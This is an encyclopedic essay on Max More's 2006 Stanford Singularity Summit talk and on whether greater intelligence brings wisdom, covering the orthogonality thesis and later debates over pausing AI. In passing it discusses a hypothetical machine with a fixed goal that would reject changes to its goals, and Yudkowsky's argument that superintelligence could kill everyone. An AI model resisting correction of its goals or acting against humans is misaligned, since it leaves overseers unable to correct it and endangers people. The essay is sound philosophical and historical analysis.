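# Max More's talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit at Stanford

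## The 2006 summit and what survives of More's talk

On 13 May 2006 the philosopher Max More spoke at the Singularity Summit, a one-day public meeting at Stanford University about the prospect of intelligence far above the human level. His talk was titled "Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom?" A month earlier the organisers had put out a press release with one question for each of nine speakers, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) posted to a mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The question for More was whether our "emotional, social, psychological, ethical intelligence and self-awareness" would keep pace as our cognitive abilities grow. Cognitive abilities here are the capacities to learn, reason, remember and solve problems, as distinct from emotional maturity and good judgment about which goals to pursue. "Superwisdom" in the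 title means wisdom as far above the human level as superintelligence is in cognitive ability.

### Singularity, superintelligence, intelligence explosion

The singularity is a hypothesised future period in which superintelligence, or very fast technological change, makes present models of the future unreliable. The day's programme, which one attendee copied into the blog post *Is the singularity near?*, used the image of an "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and the programme's examples of fields were scientific creativity, social skills and "general wisdom". Taken literally, this definition answers More's question, since nothing would count as a superintelligence unless it were also very wise. His title makes sense only if great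 cognitive ability could exist without great wisdom.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which minds that can improve minds produce ever more capable successors. The statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence by one of several routes, and that the means to do so would exist within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicted in the press release that computers would pass the Turing test (passing for a person in conversation) by 2029 and that civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent" by the 2040s.

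These people did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". Kurzweil defined it by the pace of change and its effect on human life. A newspaper preview, whose opening appears in Center for Genetics and Society's *Smarter than thou?*, defined it as the point where an intelligence becomes able to improve its own programming rapidly, which is closer to Good's explosion. A week after the summit, LaBlogga (2006) complained in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* that people in the field worked in silos and had no common terminology. More's title used the plural, with one singularity for cognition and another for emotion.

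### Max More

More studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford from 1984 to 1987 and then won a fellowship in philosophy at the University of Southern California. He calls his transhumanist philosophy of continual improvement through reason and technology "extropy". Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. More also co-founded the Extropy Institute, which helped build the transhumanist movement from 1988 on. The promotional biography in Metanexus' *Max More* credits him with founding the philosophy of transhumanism itself. It ends with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposing More as a successor to the astronomer Carl Sagan in the public eye.

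His other well-known idea is the Proactionary Principle, a method for making decisions about advanced technologies, meant to keep the dangers of progress small and the benefits large. The name is a response to the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a technology should wait until its makers can show it to be safe. Extropy Institute's *Support our future* announced a two-week online meeting with keynotes on how opponents of biotechnology had used that rule.

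According to Metanexus, More had worried for two decades that technological capabilities were racing ahead of "our standard ways of thinking about future possibilities". The summit question is similar, but concerns whether emotional and ethical development may fall behind. He had also touched on it in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a published dialogue in which he traced his interest in the subject to realising how limited people are in wisdom and emotional development, as well as in their senses and bodies.

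### The event and who ran it

Stanford had hosted a similar debate in April 2000, when Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Hans Moravec took part in a symposium on "spiritual robots". Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* praised it as academia's best debate on machine intelligence in years. More was not a speaker, but More (2000), in *Hofstadter Symposium (and ExI follow-up)*, reported that he had discussed the event with Hofstadter the day before and had pressed him to address the problem of personal identity; the Extropy Institute was planning its own symposium in response. In *Extro-5 conference* the following year, More announced a video session with Kurzweil at an Extropy Institute conference. By the time Kurzweil and then Hofstadter opened the 2006 summit, More had been in conversation with both of them for years.

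The summit was free and took place in Stanford Memorial Auditorium, which had about 1,800 seats according to an event listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006). Two days beforehand, Finney (2006), in the mailing-list post *no electronics at Singularity Summit???*, spoke of 1,700 full seats and another 250 in an overflow lounge. On the day, Kurzweil's publicist reported more than 1,800 filled seats and 1,000 people on the waiting list, in a post reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. She had reason to round up, but her seat figure fits the other two. She is the only source for the size of the waiting list, although a comment under the event listing confirms that there was one and that the organisers offered seats to the first 200 people on it. By comparison, Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans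 Around As Pets?*, put the audience of the second summit, in San Francisco, at about 600.

Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, and Tyler Emerson, who directed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, moderated. The forum index *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* lists eleven speakers, with More seventh, between the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, another nanotechnology pioneer. The index seems to follow the running order, since both it and the programme copied out by the attendee put Hofstadter second. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, listed last, was to appear from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional projection.

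Accounts differ on who was in charge of the summit. The press release named Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about minds, language and computers, as the host. The Singularity Institute was one of six co-sponsors, alongside Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, the design studio MINE, the Stanford Transhumanist Association and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. When a longevity blogger called the institute the "principal driving force", Emerson replied, in a correction at the foot of Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, that the description was only "partially accurate" because the summit was a Stanford event organised by the Symbolic Systems Program.

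The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its account of the summit's origins is different. *Singularity Summit*, MIRI's archive page for the whole series, lists the founders as MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel, and does not mention the Symbolic Systems Program. The two accounts can both be true, because MIRI was describing the start of an annual conference that it went on to run, while Emerson was describing a single Saturday event at Stanford and had good reason to credit the university. Kurzweil's publicist thanked Emerson for leading the effort with Kurzweil, so the institute probably did a large share of the work under Stanford's name.

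### The record of the talk

The main evidence of More's talk is an audio recording, one of fifteen from 2006 that MIRI lists. Only Yudkowsky's recording has a transcript beside it. More's is not unusual in lacking one, since Kurzweil's keynote and all the talks from the 2008 summit lack them too. Two of the other 2006 files contain panel discussions and audience questions, but the archive does not name the panellists, so it is unclear whether More took part.

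Volunteers tried to fill the gaps. In the comments under the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, several reported typing up talks from 2008, 2009 and 2011, and one mentioned condensing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's talk to almost a third of its length. The list's only Bostrom talk is from 2006, and MIRI lists no transcript for it, which suggests that not everything the volunteers typed reached the archive. Somebody may also have transcribed More's talk, but nobody in that discussion reported doing so or offered to.

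The summit's website once carried a statement by each speaker. Bill Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate intelligent machines, read the statements a few days before the event to see whether anyone agreed with him. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) discussed Bostrom, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and McKibben individually, then reported that none of the remaining statements, which included More's, suggested a speaker who would argue for regulation. This is weak evidence, because Hibbard was an advocate of regulation and noted only what the statements lacked, but it is the only contemporary comment on what More had submitted. According to *Is the singularity near?*, a page of coverage after the summit offered audio of all the presentations and slides for most of them, but it is unclear whether More's slides were included.

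The Responsible Nanotechnology site also ran a series of live posts from the hall, and Dan Farber of the technology news site ZDNet was there with a camera. Fight Aging! gathered excerpts from this coverage soon afterwards. They cover Kurzweil's forecasts, the size of the crowd and McKibben, whose case against the "immortalists" the live blogger thought shallow, but they don't mention More. The excerpt on McKibben comes from the fifth live post, so anything the blogger wrote about More is probably in an earlier one.

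The talk survives in writing only as a title and one sentence from a press release issued a month before More spoke. The press release does not make clear whether he or the organisers worded the sentence. His argument as he gave it is available only in the recording. More's writing from other years is good evidence of what he thought about wisdom, enhancement and the singularity, but it can't establish which of those views he presented at Stanford, or whether he had changed his mind about any of them by then.

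### What people who attended wrote

Two audience members published accounts long enough to show which speakers had impressed them. *Is the singularity near?* describes three presentations as valuable, those of Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. It says Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. It calls Kurzweil perhaps the most rigorous speaker apart from Thrun, but sees little "science" in his ideas.

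Dick Lepre, who blogged about macroeconomics, posted his account on Daily Kos. Besides Kurzweil, he singled out Thrun, Drexler and John Smart, the president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation. He liked Smart because no one else seemed to have a comprehensive idea of the whole subject, good and bad. He liked Thrun for his jokes and because he "had actually done something". The year before, Thrun's team had won a 132-mile race across the Mojave desert with its driverless car.

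Neither man mentions More, but that doesn't mean the talk went badly. Eleven people spoke that day, so any short account was likely to leave most of them out, and neither writer gives a verdict on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Personal taste also shaped the accounts. Lepre admired Drexler, while the other attendee remembered him mainly for looking bored and not coming back after lunch. Both men praised Thrun, who had an advantage over the philosophers because he could show a working robot. A third post, *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), appeared the next day and follows the same pattern. It mentions Thrun's videos of the car, Hofstadter's home-made cartoons against the idea of uploading a human mind to a computer, and the novelist Cory Doctorow photographing the audience from the stage.

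Lepre was "stunned" by what he called the reactionary attitude of many speakers and much of the audience, by which he meant their fear that Kurzweil's future would end in disaster. He did not name the speakers. According to one of the posts that Fight Aging! excerpted, the speakers with the most reactionary views got the loudest applause. Both writers were enthusiasts for technology, so "reactionary" may cover anything from McKibben's outright opposition to ordinary caution. A talk on whether wisdom would keep up with intelligence could have struck either writer as one more worry or as a welcome change from the forecasts.

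## Whether greater intelligence brings greater wisdom

More's own answer survives only in sound, so what follows is an analysis of his question and not a summary of his talk.

Max More asked two different questions. One, in the press release that Yudkowsky circulated, was whether "our" emotional and ethical capacities would keep up with our cognitive ones. "Our" refers to people, whose memory or reasoning might improve through drugs, implants or better tools, and "keep up" implies that some abilities may grow faster than others. The other question, in the talk's title, was about superintelligence, which may be a machine that was never human. The summit programme, as reproduced in *Is the singularity near?*, allowed for both people and machines by referring to "any future intellect, possibly strong artificial intelligence".

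Greater intelligence could make machines wise but leave enhanced people as rash as before, or the reverse, because the two start out differently. An enhanced person already has human emotions, an upbringing and friends who will criticize them, while a machine starts with whatever its makers gave it.

Other people had both worries at the time. Three days before the summit, Hibbard warned that if some humans became radically more intelligent and kept their competitive instincts, most people would not want the resulting society. A writer for Reason (2007) described the machine version, in which an AI "baby", raised in a virtual world and able to boost its own intelligence without limit, became superintelligent with "the emotional and moral stability of a teenage boy".

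More's other writing suggests that he saw intellect and character as separate things to improve. In the 2002 dialogue he listed wisdom and emotional development among human limitations. *Hyperagency and Hope*, his abstract for a 2009 conference, lists "cognitive capability" and "emotional and behavioral refinement" as different natural limits that transhumanists want to overcome. On this view, technology could narrow the gap between intelligence and wisdom as well as widen it. But he wrote the abstract after the summit, so it is not evidence that he said this at Stanford.

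### What could fall behind

The press release lists five capacities and defines none of them, so these readings are inferences from ordinary usage.

Emotional intelligence is the ability to notice and manage feelings, one's own and other people's. It could lag behind reasoning because feelings depend on the body and on old habits, which faster reasoning may not change. Social intelligence is skill at reading people and getting on with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse on the wise person's ability to see when someone who is smiling is hurt or frightened. Hursthouse thinks this kind of wisdom depends on long experience of life. An enhanced person might even lose some of it if ordinary people came to seem slow and not worth attention.

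"Psychological intelligence", the vaguest item, probably means understanding why people think and act as they do. It could lag because enhanced people would have motives and moods that nobody had seen. Ethical intelligence would cover both judging hard cases well and giving those judgments due weight. New powers may raise moral questions faster than people settle them, and a person may see what is right but not care much about it.

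That leaves self-awareness, which is knowledge of one's own motives and blind spots. The same encyclopedia entry reports Valerie Tiberius's view that wise people check whether their lives match their values and adjust when they find a mismatch. More reasoning power could help people do this, but it could equally help them make excuses for the mismatch.

An invented case illustrates how wisdom might lag behind intelligence. Suppose a woman's memory and reasoning speed rise tenfold while her impulse control and self-knowledge stay the same. Her brother insults her at dinner. She can still hold her tongue for only about three seconds, but in that time she now does what used to be thirty seconds' worth of thinking. That may be enough for her to see that he is tired and let the remark go. If she doesn't let it go, she stays angry for half an hour, as she always has, and does five hours' worth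 of thinking while angry. She remembers every slight since childhood and builds a case against him that he can't answer. Because she knows herself no better than before, she mistakes that case for a fair judgment when most of it is anger.

Faster thinking makes up for some of her weak impulse control, because she can foresee the consequences in time to stop. It helps less with her poor self-knowledge, since she does more reasoning but is no better at telling when to distrust it. Real abilities may not be this separate. With a better memory, for example, she might learn from past quarrels how she behaves when she is angry.

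### How much depends on definitions

The programme's definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", which settles More's title question by definition. It matches almost word for word one that Bostrom had given a few years earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One can still ask, though, whether a machine that far surpassed people in science and engineering would also have the wisdom it needed to count as a superintelligence.

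A definition of wisdom that doesn't mention superintelligence gives a better test. Torres (2010), in *On Why It Might Be Wise To Think More About Wisdom*, reports one from the philosopher Sharon Ryan. A person is wise if and only if he or she meets four conditions:

1. having extensive factual and theoretical knowledge;
2. knowing how to live well;
3. succeeding at living well;
4. having very few unjustified beliefs.

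Greater cognitive ability helps a mind acquire knowledge. Torres points out that it may even become necessary, because human knowledge grows while the unenhanced mind's capacity stays about the same, so having "extensive" knowledge means knowing more each decade. Greater ability should also help a mind avoid unjustified beliefs, though less reliably. Bostrom expected artificial intellects to guard easily against some human biases but risk mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make".

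Knowing how to live well is harder to get from raw ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom* gives the philosopher Robert Nozick's long list of what such knowledge includes, such as knowing one's real motives, when a goal is sufficiently achieved, and which limitations to accept. A person can reason out some of this, but some of it probably takes years of living. Succeeding at living well is harder still. According to the same entry, wildly reckless people are not wise, however much they know about life. The woman in the example could meet every other condition for wisdom and still fail this one by how she acts at dinner.

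It is unclear what success at living well would mean for a machine. Bostrom also thought a superintelligence could perfectly well have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine would have general wisdom far beyond any human's by his definition. It would meet Ryan's knowledge condition and might describe a good human life better than any person could. It might also live very well if that means achieving one's goals, but it would fail if living well means having goals worth achieving. Greater intelligence would not help unless it also changed the machine's goals.

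Psychologists' accounts of wisdom are closer to More's list than to the programme's definition. Grossmann (2024), in *Wisdom*, describes it as sound judgment in complex situations, and says wise people show qualities such as intellectual humility, attention to diverse perspectives and self-reflection. A larger memory or quicker reasoning would not obviously produce any of these.

### The argument that wisdom follows

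The best early statement of the argument for yes is also Bostrom's, and it has three steps:

1. Some ethical questions have correct answers, which reasoning and the weighing of evidence can reach.
2. A superintelligence would reason and weigh evidence better than people do.
3. It would therefore answer those questions more accurately than people do.

He extended this to policy and long-term planning. People unsure how to value an outcome could ask the machine to estimate what they would conclude after very long and careful thought, with better memories and more intelligence.

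This argument implies that the machine would have good moral judgment, but superwisdom also requires it to act on that judgment. The machine might give excellent advice on ethics and have no interest in following it. Bostrom did not claim that a machine which knows what is right will act on it. He wrote that the designers would have to specify the machine's original motivations, and that the whole human future might depend on how well they did it.

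Some people think history shows that greater intelligence brings greater wisdom. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung recounts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. Most of the outstanding researchers left and spoke out against Hitler, while much of the German population went along with him. The example is weaker than it looks, because many of those who left were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they needed no special insight to see what the regime was.

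The post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes a more general argument from Aaronson. He says that anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are independent in practice can no longer regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". This has some force for enhanced humans. A fairly good reply for machines is that education may improve people by working on sympathies they already have, so a machine without any could learn the same facts without changing its goals.

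### The argument that it doesn't

The best-known argument that greater intelligence need not bring greater wisdom is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), six years after the summit. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the digits of pi for ever. If wisdom includes having good goals, then intelligence does not guarantee wisdom.

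He allowed for some exceptions, though neither supports the case for superwisdom. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a clever mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

One objection is that enough intelligence would bring true moral beliefs, and with them the right motives. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he argued that even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them.

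Dung discusses a related objection from Müller and Cannon, who argue that humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, so a superintelligence should certainly be able to. Dung accepts that it might have this ability and might even know which goals are right, but argues that it would usually have no reason to switch. Someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to start supporting the opponents, because that would make the team's victory less likely. In the same way, a machine whose only goal was paperclips would judge a proposed change to that goal by how many paperclips it would yield.

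This reply is strong when applied to machines with a single fixed goal, but much weaker when applied to the people in the press release question. Bostrom had more or less conceded this in the earlier paper, where he used the same reasoning to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. He noted that humans have competing drives that vary with their state, and may have no top goal. An enhanced person could well reason her way to better or worse aims.

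The thesis is also weaker than its name suggests. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, arguments of this kind show only that almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically or physically impossible, but many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", a much stronger claim. The thesis would still be true if high intelligence and good goals usually went together in the minds that people actually build. Bostrom said in a footnote that it was about logical possibility, not about how easy any given goal would be to build in. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett use the thesis against what they call an unspoken assumption, that AI systems which perform better will also be more moral. The weak claim is enough for this purpose, because they need to show only that greater intelligence does not guarantee morality.

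Bostrom's 2012 definition of intelligence raises the reverse of the problem with the programme, because it leaves out wisdom, which his earlier definition of superintelligence included. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom wrote that such a man may be irrational but need not be unintelligent, since he could still plan perfectly. Hardly anyone would call him wise. More's question is hard only if intelligence means something between planning alone, which makes the answer an easy no, and excellence at everything, which makes it an easy yes. Human intelligence falls within that range.

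There is at least some evidence on this question for humans. According to Torres, the psychologist Robert Sternberg has often pointed out that IQ scores have risen across most of the world, a trend known as the Flynn effect, yet the world seems no more secure. Torres also cites Paul Baltes and colleagues, who found that traits such as openness to experience and creativity predicted wisdom better than intelligence did.

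Sternberg's observation suggests that more intelligence is not enough, but little beyond that. The security of the world also depends on weapons, governments and luck, and nobody knows how the same decades would have gone with lower scores. Better test results may also reflect schooling and practice with similar problems more than any deep change in ability. Torres replies that intelligence could still be necessary for wisdom without being sufficient, which fits Ryan's first condition. Baltes's work is more direct evidence, but its value depends on how well it measures wisdom. The philosopher Jason Swartwood, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that what psychologists measure is different from practical wisdom as philosophers understand it.

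Even if people's wisdom fell behind their intelligence, it might catch up later. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could help humans increase their emotional as well as their intellectual capabilities, and he listed fine-grained control of mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies it would probably develop. This help depends on the superintelligence having good goals. People who could control their own motivation would also have to decide what to want, and they may not yet be wise enough to decide well.

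## More's idea of the singularity and of humans merging with machines

More had written about the singularity since at least 1998. He consistently expected very fast change and eventually superintelligence, but no sudden break with the past. None of these texts records what he said in the Stanford talk, although one interview dates from later in 2006.

### The 1998 comment on Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea of the singularity, and thirteen sent comments, including More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who all later spoke at the summit. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Vinge then replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list. More evidently still thought the symposium worth reading fifteen years later, since More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted it in *The Transhumanist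 Reader*.

More questioned two assumptions. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reached the human level. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come and agreed that it would then be easy to speed up, but thinking faster does not necessarily mean thinking better. Vinge had pointed out that a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. Going beyond human intelligence in kind would take new ideas about how intelligence works, and More saw no reason to expect AIs to find them quickly. He argued that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not worked out how to raise it. Large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

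The comparison with cognitive scientists is the weak point in More's argument, because they can't copy or rewrite the brains they study, while an AI could test changes on copies of its own program. More anticipated this objection by arguing that a community of people can match one fast AI by dividing up the work, but his answer doesn't cover a community of fast AIs. He conceded that millions of them working together would bring swift improvements, but still not a radical break.

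The other assumption was that everything would change within weeks of the first greater-than-human intelligence. More considered this even less likely, and thought computer scientists were more prone to assume it than economists were. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would keep working at their own pace. Physical changes would also take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived first. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise how they worked.

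As an invented example, suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two spent thinking and eight on trials and approval. A mind a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in under a day, but trials and approval would still take eight years. A superintelligence might design shorter trials, but it would have to persuade a regulator to accept them.

More thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. One or two would make little difference. He thought the most likely route to superintelligence was closer integration of people and machines. In that case, it could spread widely and speed up change more, though he still expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

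Vinge never really answered the economic argument. On the jump from human-level AI, he described a more pessimistic scenario than More's, in which people never build even human-level AI because large software systems keep failing. On speed, he referred More to the reason he had given Bostrom, which Finney (1998) quoted on the mailing list: people are building devices that can run simulations faster than brains can. Simulations could replace some of the experiments that More said a fast mind would have to wait for, but they would not replace investors or regulators.

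Hanson, who also doubted Vinge's timing, objected that processors had become vastly faster over a century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney suggested that the world's computers combined might still be too weak for the effect to show. Vinge did not change his mind. In the same thread, he ranked a "very hard takeoff", an extremely rapid transition from human-level to far greater intelligence, as the most likely outcome and enhancing human intelligence as joint third. But he told More that a soft, or gradual, takeoff would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

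### Wall, AI-singularity and surge

The dialogue with Kurzweil appeared on Kurzweil's website in February 2002, and More still features it on his own site. In it, More distinguished three senses of "singularity".

In the "wall" version of the singularity, people can say nothing useful about the future beyond a certain point in time. Some put that point at a fixed date, often around 2035, but More noted that it could keep moving ahead as people advance. In the AI-singularity, which he associated with Moravec, superintelligent AI immediately follows human-level AI and leaves people behind. In happier versions, the AIs bring people up to their own level by uploading human minds. The surge is a fast but continuous transition to a "posthuman" condition, in which people no longer age and can redesign their bodies, intellects and emotions.

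More expected the surge. He thought computing, neuroscience and biotechnology were already converging toward it, and it did not require the rate of change to approach infinity. It also allowed people to become posthuman in stages and at different times. For example, he thought they would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence. He considered a single runaway AI possible but less likely. In 1998 he had offered the surge as an alternative to the singularity. He now called it a kind of singularity, though his forecast had changed less than his terminology.

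Kurzweil replied with a model of how computing grows. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Together these give a surge, meaning exponential growth that becomes very steep but is finite at every date. Moravec had told Kurzweil that this was too pessimistic, because inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip design that doubles the computing done by the same circuits together give a fourfold gain. If power therefore grows exponentially with knowledge (*V* = e^*W*), the result is a wall, meaning that the solution becomes infinite at a definite moment. The two men agreed that this was too optimistic, but found that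 even *V* = *W*² produces an infinity. Kurzweil concluded that a small difference in assumptions determines whether the result is a wall or a surge.

More called the trend analysis compelling but did not accept that the outcome was inevitable. He said the equations might describe how fast people develop new technology but not how fast they put it to use. As a business consultant, he had seen companies buy good software and fail with it because they had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives.

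He also predicted that people would eventually understand emotions and social processes well enough to adjust them, but probably not until close to the singularity. Until then, emotional development would lag behind technology, and psychology and culture would hold progress back. This prediction bears directly on the question he raised at Stanford four years later.

Kurzweil accepted that different parts of society move at different speeds but denied that the slow ones hold back the fast. He pointed out that some farmers still plough with oxen, and that this has not slowed the design of microprocessors. The example is good evidence that slow adopters don't hold back invention, but it doesn't address the companies More described, which already had the software and couldn't use it.

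More and Kurzweil still gave similar dates. More thought the surge would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was the middle of the century. Kurzweil estimated 2045 and remarked that their estimates might be only about five years apart.

### Passive singularitarians

More feared that otherwise rational people would hope for the singularity in the way many religious believers hope for a rapture, in which God suddenly carries the saved away to a better place. He feared this especially if they thought the singularity would come on a particular date and as the inevitable result of other people's work. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians". His example was the distressing number of advocates of very long life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He also criticised Vinge,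 whom he admired, for writing of all the old rules vanishing "in the blink of an eye".

Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity but defended the longing for salvation. He suggested that people might have it so that they will anticipate the singularity. More asked who could have given it to them for that purpose, since nobody designed human beings. Kurzweil then said that the longing evolved because it is useful to a species that can extend its own abilities. This explanation doesn't need a designer, but it doesn't show that the longing evolved for that reason. More's explanation is simpler. He thought the longing might be a side effect of the desire to solve problems, which leads people who feel helpless to look for a higher power, whether a god or a tax accountant.

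The warning fits More's view that the surge was likely but not inevitable. He said it would take hard work and "some wisdom and luck". Terrorists or a cultural revolt against change could stop it in some places or, less probably, everywhere.

### Merging with machines

Both men expected human-machine convergence, in which human minds merge with artificial intelligence until the two are no longer separate. More thought superintelligence would probably emerge either from large networks of computers and their users or from increasingly close links between people and computers. He used "computer" loosely to include sensors, processors and networks. Biological enhancement would help in the early stages, but biology would later become a vestigial part of human nature.

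More thought merging with machines was one of the likelier ways to reach superintelligence, while Kurzweil expected it mainly after machines had matched people. Kurzweil predicted that scientists would work out the principles of the human brain and reproduce them in machines by 2029. Biological and artificial intelligence would then become more closely linked for a brief period, after which artificial intelligence would far exceed anything an unenhanced person could do.

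More and Kurzweil also differed over what to call the result. When More spoke of "the remaining human future", Kurzweil objected that this sounded as if people were about to lose something. He preferred "post biological" to "post human", because the new intelligence would come from human designs and brains and should keep the better human values. More had said at the start that human values should steer the technology, and he did not object.

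The summit gave two versions of More's question, one about "our" development and one about superintelligence. His view of merging may explain why the two could be taken as the same question. If superintelligence grows out of enhanced people, its wisdom depends on theirs. This is an inference, but it fits the concern with human wisdom that began his dialogue.

### The interview after the summit

The closest written evidence to the talk is Gundolf Freyermuth's interview with More in *The Future Hasn't Started Yet*. Freyermuth says the Stanford summit took place "this May", so the interview dates from 2006. More corrected and authorised the text, so it is reliable evidence of his views at the time.

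More called himself "a little bit of a Singularity skeptic". He accepted that change was accelerating and that people would eventually achieve superintelligence, but he didn't believe in a single point of maximum acceleration. He said that someone from a few hundred years ago could not have imagined much of modern life but would still recognise a lot of it.

He was more specific about emotion than in 2002. "Our big block is the lack of emotional intelligence," he told Freyermuth, attributing it to the brain's wiring. Signals pass easily from the emotional centres to the thinking regions, so the sight of a dangerous animal immediately triggers the right thought. Few pathways run the other way, so the conscious mind has little access to its own emotions. More suggested that people might one day strengthen these return pathways, perhaps with microscopic robots, and would become wiser by integrating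 emotion and reason instead of letting one drive the other. He exaggerated in saying that the higher apes have no such pathways, because even monkeys have nerve fibres running from the frontal cortex to the amygdala, a centre of emotion. His proposal depends only on the weaker claim that these pathways give poor control over emotion.

More did not think better brains would be enough. People could misuse them "very badly", and their habits of thought and the institutions they lived under also mattered. He said many technologists who expected a singularity overlooked these obstacles. In his worst case, people would plug their brains into virtual entertainment and lose interest in achieving anything real. In his best case, they would gradually re-engineer themselves, without a central plan, until the whole human race was sane.

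This nearly answers the summit question. Intelligence alone would not produce wisdom, but people could work on wisdom directly, through both their brains and their institutions.

### AI risk and proposals to pause

More still had doubts about the speed of the singularity in 2025. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, that June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. The June essay opens with the same two subjects as his 1998 comment, the economic brakes on AI's practical effects and the supposedly immediate move to superintelligence. A reader commented on the August essay that American productivity had grown by 110 percent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 percent in the next 35 years. More agreed that there was no trend towards faster growth. He added that AI might change this, though there was no sign of it yet, and that many enthusiasts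 expected a break in the trend anyway.

More opposes pausing AI. In a late 2025 essay, summarized in Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts*, he rejected two analogies that advocates of a pause like to use: the fear before the first atomic test in 1945 that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He argued that both cases involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable risks, while AI is global, diffuse and uncertain. This is a good reason to expect a pause to be hard to enforce, but not to think the danger is small, since a risk that nobody can quantify may also be large.

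More argues for developing AI partly on the grounds that delay also harms people. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that in an online debate on 9 January 2026, he stressed that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that artificial general intelligence could help. An unsigned summary of the debate, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), adds that he thought only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to freedom.

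David Wood, a futurist who respects More's work, had objected to an earlier version of this case in *The rise of AI* (2023). He thought it left people only two choices, stopping AI out of fear or rushing to get the benefits. He compared AI to a dangerous river between travellers and the mountains they want to reach, and thought they should look for a better crossing or build a bridge before going on. Developing AI more slowly and carefully in this way would not obviously require a world dictatorship.

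Yudkowsky raised a more fundamental objection in the 2026 debate. He argued that a superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone, because nobody understands the inner workings of such systems well enough to make them care about people. If he is right, AI can't save anyone from ageing. More replied that this was compelling as a story but not as a proof. He saw no evident reason for AIs with different starting points, training and pressures to converge on the same hostile behaviour, and said some might settle for good enough results or make trade-offs. But AIs could be dangerous without behaving alike. Yudkowsky's point that a single AI with a thousand goals is no safer than one with a single goal, if none of the goals is friendly to people, also applies to a thousand AIs. More's reply works only if some of the AIs care about people or have lasting reasons to deal with them.

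More's scepticism about large language models also weakens his argument from ageing. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts whether these models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. If he is right, a short pause in developing them would cause fewer deaths than his argument implies, although it would also prevent less danger.

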